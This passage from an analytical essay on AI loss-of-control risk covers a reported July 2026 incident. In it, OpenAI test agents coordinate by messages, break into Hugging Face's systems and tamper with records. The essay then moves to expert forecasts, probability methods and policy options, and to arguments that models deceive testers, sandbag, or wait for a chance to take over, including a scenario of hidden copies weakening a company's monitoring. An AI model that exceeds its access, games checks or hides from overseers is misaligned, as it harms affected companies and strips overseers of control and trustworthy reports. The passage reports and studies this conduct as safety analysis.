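It also complicates a popular version of that idea, in which an AI system resists being switched off because it cannot achieve its goal afterwards. Some agents ended their own runs early, or risked doing so, to gather information for the others. This does not refute the theory, because several of them had written that their own task was probably lost already, so they had little reason to keep going. But a forecaster who expected each agent to protect itself would have been wrong.

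The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the records found three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. But one agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

This incident was a loss of control under the broad definition that Uuk and colleagues used, because for some days OpenAI could neither predict nor steer what its agents were doing. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The incident does not meet the strict definition, because people got control back. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and OpenAI later deactivated the research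 model.

The incident did not test the most serious claims. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reasoned a great deal about getting past automated checks but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of this model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

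OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that customers normally get. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hundredfold reduction matters less if a hundred times as many agents are running, and the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

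OpenAI's own findings also make the outlier look less strange. When it reviewed earlier training, it found that models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for breaking into parts of their environment, and that this behaviour had become more common as training continued. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop. The smaller cases were evidence of the problem two months before the large one, but nobody connected them in time.

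In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, written before the investigators had reported, computer scientist Cal Newport took a more sceptical view. He pointed out that agents in ExploitGym commonly ignore the flaw they are supposed to use, which he saw as a sign that language models are unpredictable rather than evidence of rogue intelligence. He was right that "rogue" explains nothing. But unpredictability alone does not explain well why hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for several days, and an unpredictable system that can break into a company's computers is worrying even without rogue intelligence.

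Cotra is at the other extreme in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay she wrote in a personal capacity after helping to run the investigation. She had expected a few agents that had each broken out separately and wanted the answers to their tasks, but she was wrong about the scale, the messages, the motive, the sacrifices and the tampering with records. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, and that those copies might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its research.

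Each step in this sequence is conceivable, and Cotra knows the evidence better than almost anyone. But "more than halfway" is not a measurement, because nobody knows the total distance or whether the remaining steps are harder than those already taken. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, which provides little evidence about whether future agents will have goals that lead them to try to fool people for months. Her six-month forecast is also hard to check, because it concerns what agents will be able to do, and a successful secret deployment would be difficult to find.

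One objection to the constructed scenarios does not apply to the July incident, because nobody scripted it or planted a temptation for the agents to find. The impossible tasks were an accident of the kind that happens in any large software project, and the company the agents attacked was real. But the incident occurred in a test of hacking with safeguards removed, so it is a much better guide to another large hacking test, with a similar model and similar defences, than to an ordinary office.

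Experts can therefore use evidence from existing systems to predict fairly well what the next models will be able to do, and to identify some of the ways they will misbehave. The premise that such evidence cannot replace a check on the feared event is too strong if it means that the evidence is worthless. The premise is about right for permanent loss of control, where no kind of evidence from existing systems is enough to establish the claim. Whether a series of smaller predictions could eventually give experts a track record on predicting loss of control is a separate question.

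### How official assessments grade the evidence

The International AI Safety Report makes a similar distinction, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base "uneven". There is robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The report presents four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's, and does not choose one as its forecast. It makes no policy recommendations and leaves governments to weigh the danger of acting too early against that of waiting too long.

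This grading is sensible, but the report covers only evidence published before December 2025. Its judgement that existing systems could not cause loss of control rested partly on their inability to operate on their own for long. Seven months later, agents at OpenAI worked for days on projects nobody had assigned them. They did so on OpenAI's computers and within runs that OpenAI had started. The judgement may therefore still be correct, but one of the reasons for it is now weaker.

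The United Nations set up the International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform UN deliberations, and its members took their places in February 2026. The Straits Times reports in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* that at an event in New York on 21 September, several members objected to the tone of recent warnings. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had said that month that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer builds frontier AI and has an interest in keeping people calm about it, though this doesn't show that she is wrong.

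Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said people should separate what scientists know about the risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from that knowledge, which experts still disagree about. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face is known, and Cotra's route from it to a takeover is extrapolation. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, so if the two bodies reach the same conclusions, their agreement will be weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with separate leaders, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another.

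## Can governments act on expert judgement that cannot be checked?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said that present models posed little risk but put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The same week Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Officials cannot check either statement, and tests of current models do not settle them, but officials must still choose a response, even if they choose to do nothing.

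### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should set aside estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept extinction forecasting as academic work but object to using it to justify policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a number alone is not an explanation. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence.

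Most risk estimates start from a base rate, which requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it chooses, a difference it can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

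When there are no past cases, forecasters can sometimes derive a probability from a theory. Astronomers partly do this for large asteroids, by combining counts of small impacts with the physics of large ones. But there is no accepted theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated from comparisons with the brain how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates rely on shaky assumptions and do not address whether people would lose control of such a system.

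The remaining basis is personal judgement. An outsider could still trust it if the forecaster had a good track record, which Goldman thought might be the best test. Narayanan and Kapoor think this test fails here, even for people who have forecast other things well, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

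If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her floor of ε = 0.01 affects only one forecast in 100. Under the common logarithmic scoring rule, it worsens her average score by on the order of ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, so telling the two people apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

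This is a good argument against relying on total scores, but it does not rule out detecting a habit of exaggerating small probabilities. The huge numbers come from mixing a few unlikely events with many ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events. If she is right, about ten of them should happen. If none does, she has almost certainly exaggerated, because the chance of that result with accurate forecasts is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Her record on those events may still not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

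Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, where they spend their days among others who believe it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to guess high, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. A government need not accept that premise. One reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

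### A tournament that changed few minds

Many of the numbers in this dispute come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a history of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI or other risks. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked through four stages, discussed their forecasts in teams and explained their reasoning in writing, with prizes for good explanations.

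The organisers could not score forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This method is called reciprocal scoring. The table gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

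| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual forecasts differed more than the medians did. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish it from zero on the institute's graph.

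The teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI system would have many possible means, including engineered diseases, and might have to succeed only once. After months of debate, few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

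Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked respondents to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

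A related study compared a "concerned" group, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, with a group of sceptics, who put it at 0.1%. Lohn (2026) reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. More discussion of AI is unlikely to resolve such a difference, so a government that waits for experts to agree on a probability may wait indefinitely.

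It is unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have mostly shown their skill on short-range political and economic questions, and Hadshar acknowledges limited evidence that it extends to AI or to distant dates. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks than their colleagues. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median risk of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. There is some evidence that people who do well on this measure are also better at short-range forecasting, but the superforecasters did better on it mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

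The two groups did agree about priorities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may still want the same next step.

### What newer surveys add

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are old. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a more recent Delphi survey of 272 experts. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. They still put five of the risks above 10% even with cost-effective precautions.

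These figures look far more alarming than the tournament's, but the survey set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Losses of more than $100 billion would qualify, and a single hurricane can cost that much. The survey also reports means, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is nearly 11%.

The figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The experts probably did not mean that, since many of the risks overlap. MIT concludes that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. That may be true, but a government that applied those frameworks here would be treating averaged guesses as measured failure rates.

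Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") covers an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers who had published on AI. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't be used to estimate that danger because the sample is small and a risk can be plausible without being probable.

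### Allowing for a flawed argument

When an expert calculates a risk, the result holds only if the calculation is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, which found a flaw in an early review of collider safety, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

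The expert supplies only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report gives this probability as one in a billion. A reader finds the report solid and gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but thinks the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is about a thousand times the reported estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

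Ord and his colleagues think that a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also say that an argument can go wrong in its underlying theory, the model built on that theory, or the calculation. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that the whole case is flawed.

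The same formula also reduces very high estimates. Suppose somebody argues that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A listener gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound and otherwise puts the risk at 0.1%. The total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 5%. So even a listener who thinks the argument is very likely unsound ends up with a risk that most people would consider very large.

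That 5% depends on the listener's view of the risk if the argument fails. Someone who thought that AI would be dangerous for other reasons might put that risk at 20%, and would end up at 23%. An official can find rough figures for how often published papers turn out to be wrong, but no comparable record exists for arguments about loss of control. The formula keeps a government from taking an expert's number at face value, whether it is high or low, but someone still has to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it were.

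### Acting before the evidence is in

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of frontier AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach that relies on empirical evidence. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in response.

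The California report discussed what Bengio's International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The California report took no side on any bill, but it argued that evidence includes more than harms already observed, and that governments can also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies.

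Its example is that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. This is true but not very helpful for AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions. Comparisons with past industries are easier to dispute, as the disagreement over reference classes shows.

An official can recognise the dilemma without believing any expert's probability estimate. They need only accept that experts cannot rule the danger out and that it might arrive with little warning. But the claim about warning is also an expert judgement, and it matters because waiting would be much less dangerous if loss of control were sure to follow years of clear and growing trouble.

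The law professor Tokson (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He points out that governments have regulated genetic modification and acted on pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities. He grants, however, that AI is more uncertain than any of these. For a technology with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

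A government that uses maximin still has to judge probabilities. Any technology could conceivably end in disaster, so Tokson limits the strategy to "nontrivial" risks, and someone has to decide which risks those are. Strict regulation may also have a terrible worst case, for instance if it lets a less careful country take the lead in AI. The government then has to compare two remote disasters, and maximin doesn't help it decide which is more likely.

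Tokson also disputes that the risk is beyond estimation. He would divide it into parts that have some precedent, estimate each one and multiply. AI systems already exceed people at chess and many other tasks, some have pursued goals their developers did not intend, and humans have driven less capable species to extinction. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had made such an estimate for 2070, which Hadshar summarises:

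- a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems that are capable and strategic enough to be dangerous;
- an 80% chance of strong incentives to do so;
- a 40% chance that it will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power than superficially attractive ones that do;
- a 65% chance that some of the latter will cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them together gives about 14%. Splitting the estimate into steps lets a critic object to a particular one, but it does not make the answer precise. If every figure were 20 percentage points lower, the product would be about 2%, and if every figure were 20 points higher, it would be 43%.

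Tokson would give experts a great deal of authority. He says policymakers should listen when a majority of experts warn of catastrophe, and he cites a survey in which most AI experts put the long-run chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. But in the 2022 tournament, most of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% or less. The questions differed, but a government that follows the majority will want to know which experts were asked and what they were asked.

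### How low should the bar be?

The philosopher Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one for every ten million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole human species. How the limit applies to AI depends on what counts as one trial.

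Price concludes that people who dismiss a warning about AI should have a heavier burden of proof than those who give it, because wrongly dismissing the warning could do far more harm than wrongly heeding it. Criminal courts similarly demand more from the prosecution because they would rather acquit some guilty people than convict innocent ones. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that referred to "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk, because he thinks its editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

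Price compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's rubber seals fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about one in 100. Challenger had flown nine times without disaster, too few flights to rule out even a failure rate of one in four at 95% confidence. Price acknowledges that the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part they were worried about, but AI researchers have a much less direct link to the systems they fear.

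Narayanan and Kapoor object that reasoning from enormous stakes resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward or punishment makes it rational to believe in God. The same problem arises when the stakes are finite, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill 80 million. With stakes that large, a small probability can justify almost any measure, and whoever supplies the probability in effect decides the policy.

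The formula for flawed arguments strengthens the objection. To show that an imagined catastrophe has less than a one in ten million chance of happening, an expert would need an argument with hardly any chance of being wrong. Such arguments are rare, so very few dangers that anyone can describe would fall below Price's bar.

This matters less if the bar is used only to decide what deserves attention. Price's rule is about which risks to watch, not how much to spend on them. Looking into an unlikely danger can be cheap, as the asteroid search was, while stopping an industry is expensive and may create dangers of its own. An official who investigates has to believe only that the experts giving the warning are not talking nonsense. Ending the investigation because other experts are reassuring would require more trust in them than anyone has earned on this subject.

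### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks officials have been wrong to ask experts for a single probability, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a person who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the person knows of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, which would make four in total, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

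An expert's view of AI can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. She might also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which gives the same probability, though she has hardly any evidence either way. Lohn shows that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe and how much they do not know.

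When the method combines several experts' judgements, the result depends on how it treats the part of each judgement not assigned to catastrophe, and can also depend on the rule used to combine them. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance for both, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the remainder is certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule gives 4% for both figures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. An adviser could therefore choose the treatment or rule that would alarm or calm a minister.

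Lohn's practical advice does not depend on those rules. He recommends that officials keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He warns that they should be as sceptical of these answers as of the probability. They would still be relying on the expert, but could better judge how much to do so. An expert who says 25% and then admits to being 99.6% ignorant is asking for much less deference than one who says only 25%.

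### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would supply the missing evidence.

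They list 15 objectives for governments. Among other things, developers would register their frontier systems, assess the risks, let independent experts assess them too, report serious incidents and keep a written procedure for shutting systems down. The law would protect employees who reported violations. Governments could pursue these objectives without deciding whether loss of control is more likely than, say, a biological attack. They found that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully met only one objective, by having a government AI institute.

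Casper and colleagues argue partly that the existing evidence is biased. Companies that would be regulated do or pay for much of the research, and have little reason to publish findings that embarrass them. Lawyers advise firms to avoid writing about dangers in case the documents end up in court. Casper and colleagues recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. They also complain that five of the 17 academics behind a 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed their ties to industry. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which also recommends independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

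Developers may find 15 sets of requirements burdensome, and what they disclose could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that stricter laws would follow only if legislators found the information persuasive. A more serious difficulty is that reporting alone does not stop a dangerous system. If one arrived suddenly, even an accurate report might come too late to act on.

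These rules require less trust in experts than most alternatives, because a government only has to accept that the question is worth investigating. Even Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that would still do more good than harm if the risk turned out to be negligible, and many of the 15 objectives seem to fit that description. Experts would still choose what companies must measure, and they would explain what the results meant.

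### Adversary hearings

The experts will often disagree about what the results mean. For trans-scientific questions, Weinberg favoured adversary hearings, in which each side questions the other's witnesses.

At a public hearing on Hubinger's 10% estimate, his opponents could ask him which steps it depends on, how likely he thinks each one is, and what he would expect to see by next year if he were wrong. He could ask the same of anyone who says the risk is zero. In 1976, a swine flu adviser asked what evidence would change the vaccination plan, and nobody answered. Witnesses at a public hearing would find such questions harder to avoid.

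The 2022 tournament suggests that the witnesses would not change one another's minds, but the hearing is for the officials who have to decide. The better performer might sway them, though, and an AI company can afford more coaching than a university department. Giving each side equal time can also make a lopsided dispute look balanced, which benefited the tobacco companies.

An official who decides after a hearing doesn't have to defer to either side on the probability, but does depend on the witnesses to admit what they don't know and on each side to find the other's mistakes. If both sides share a blind spot, as Britain's pandemic planners did about influenza, nobody at the hearing will point it out.

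## Is the limit on expert authority permanent?

Premise 4 in the argument for a permanent limit is that each new generation of AI systems renews the gap between what researchers have observed and what they fear. If this is true, experts on loss of control will have to establish their authority again with each generation. Yet astronomers gained authority on asteroid impacts without seeing a large one. The table compares the support that experts in five fields have had for their claims.

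| Support | Asteroid impact | Nuclear winter | Pandemics | Mirror life | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past instances | Yes, in craters and rocks | None | Yes, five since 1900 | None | None in the strict sense |
| Established theory linking measurements to the event | Yes for orbits, less so for climate | Partly: good on cooling, disputed on smoke | Partly: good on spread, poor on which pathogen comes next | Partly: immunology explains how harm could occur | None that experts generally accept |
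| Parts that researchers can test separately | Yes | Yes, except leaders' decisions | Yes | Yes, with mirror-image molecules | Yes, such as abilities and tendencies |
| Smaller instances that give feedback | Small impacts | Forest and oil fires | Seasonal influenza, local outbreaks | None | Incidents that people brought under control |
| An object that exists now | Yes | Yes, weapons and cities | Often, in animals | No | No, only its predecessors |
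| An object that does not react to tests | Yes | Yes for smoke, no for leaders | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | No |

AI differs from all the others in only two rows of the table. No accepted theory links what AI researchers measure to loss of control, and AI systems may react to tests.

### What only AI experts lack

With a good theory, experts can apply what they learn from observed cases to unobserved ones. Astronomers, for example, use small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few physical assumptions, to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture.

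No theory relates a model's test results to the chance that people will lose control of a later model. People who otherwise disagree sharply about AI risk agree on this. Narayanan and Kapoor give it as one reason to distrust estimates of the chance of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also say that the field lacks strong predictive theories.

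Someone may yet find such a theory, but it would have to cover more than the AI systems themselves. An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, whereas control over AI also depends on what companies build and how governments respond.

The other row concerns the tests themselves. AI models sometimes behave better when they are being tested, whereas viruses do not. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that this makes testing before release circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or not inclined to deceive its testers, and that is one of the things the testers need to find out. He notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework listed "sandbagging", in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the abilities OpenAI did not yet test for.

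Researchers still learn something when a model fails a test, so Häggström goes too far in concluding that the whole procedure is, strictly speaking, useless. Researchers can also copy a model, rerun it from the same point and look inside it, none of which astronomers can do with an asteroid. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count access to a system's internals among the defenders' advantages, though they add that its value depends on the system's design and on investment in methods for reading it. The way models react to tests is therefore a serious handicap for experts, but better methods could reduce it.

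### Does each generation start from nothing?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Researchers hardly have time to study one leading model before another replaces it, and they have to extrapolate anew each time.

Small risks also accumulate over many releases. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said that a risk of extinction below 2% would not be enough to justify halting AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 17 models each carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98^17, or about 29%. After 35 models, it would be just over 50%.

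Nobody lost control permanently during those 17 changes of lead, but that is weak evidence about a risk of this size. Even if the chance of disaster was the same each time, the exact form of the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 16% per model, so 17 cases are too few to distinguish a 2% risk from a 15% one.

However, a new leading model may be the same kind of system as the last one. METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete has continued through several generations, which suggests that what researchers learn from one generation helps them forecast what the next can do. Engineers likewise learn things from one aircraft that help them with the next. Premise 4 is false if it means that researchers have to start over with each generation.

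### The step that nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower argument, which depends on only one gap that research cannot close, the one between the time before an AI system could overpower humanity and the time after. In the earlier period, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the later one, a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". A reader quotes their definition of the two periods in the discussion of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which also reproduces an online supplement to the book.

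The supplement compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Suppose you are thinking of giving your colleague Bob absolute power over the country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of how he would behave with an army. Similarly, an AI system that has no realistic chance of taking over may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it has such a chance.

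Researchers could try to fool a weaker system into believing it has such a chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this helps only if the system's state of mind in the simulation is the same as it would be in reality. To know that, researchers would need a theory of how the system's mind works, and they could not fully test the theory until a system really had the option. The system's mind might also change a lot as it became more capable.

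Space engineers face a milder version of this problem. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft enters the atmosphere, and that something they failed to anticipate seems to have destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. But they have precise methods for reaching unfamiliar places, and they can build another spacecraft after a crash.

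This argument applies even if progress is gradual. If a system's power grows a little every day, there may be no obvious moment when the danger begins, but methods that people developed while mistakes were survivable will still have to work once mistakes are no longer survivable. That seems right, but it does not show that the methods will fail. Engineers sometimes get an untested thing right the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.

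### Learning from smaller failures

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover a system's dangerous flaws long before it has enough power to make them catastrophic, because organisations do not hand important decisions to a new system until it has done well at less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took orders so literally would never get to run anything important. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each stage had to be safe enough before companies could expand to the next.

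This is a good answer to fears about a machine that misunderstands its instructions, because such a machine will usually fail early. It is less convincing about a system that understands what its testers want and behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address before and during deployment, partly with the help of other AI systems. They may be right, but this is a forecast about methods whose reliability is in dispute.

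The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes a good record that failed to carry over from testing to real use, with no deception involved. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed very accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when its makers tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it had relied partly on doctors' own diagnoses. Hospitals could discover the mistake by comparing the tool's warnings with what happened to patients, and could then correct it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a mistake that leaves nobody to correct it.

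Gradual deployment offers less protection from systems that companies have not yet deployed. Häggström points out that developers have to run a model internally before they can test it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still inside an OpenAI test. *AI is not normal technology* makes a broader objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

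Barak, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares draw far too sharp a line between the two periods. He argues that AI abilities have grown continuously and that different skills will pass the human level at different times. There would be many Bobs, first doing the work of interns, then of managers, and perhaps later of mayors, rather than one Bob who goes straight from mock dictator to real one. If their intentions were bad, Barak would expect increasingly large failures along the way. He allows that people might explain these failures away, but says that humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all.

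Readers of the post gave two reasons why the smaller failures might never appear, or might teach the wrong lesson. One reader imagined an AI system that wants power, believes its chance of seizing it is rising by one percentage point a day, and will try once the chance reaches a certain level. If that level is 23%, everything looks fine on day 22. The system's behaviour then changes suddenly, even though its abilities have grown smoothly.

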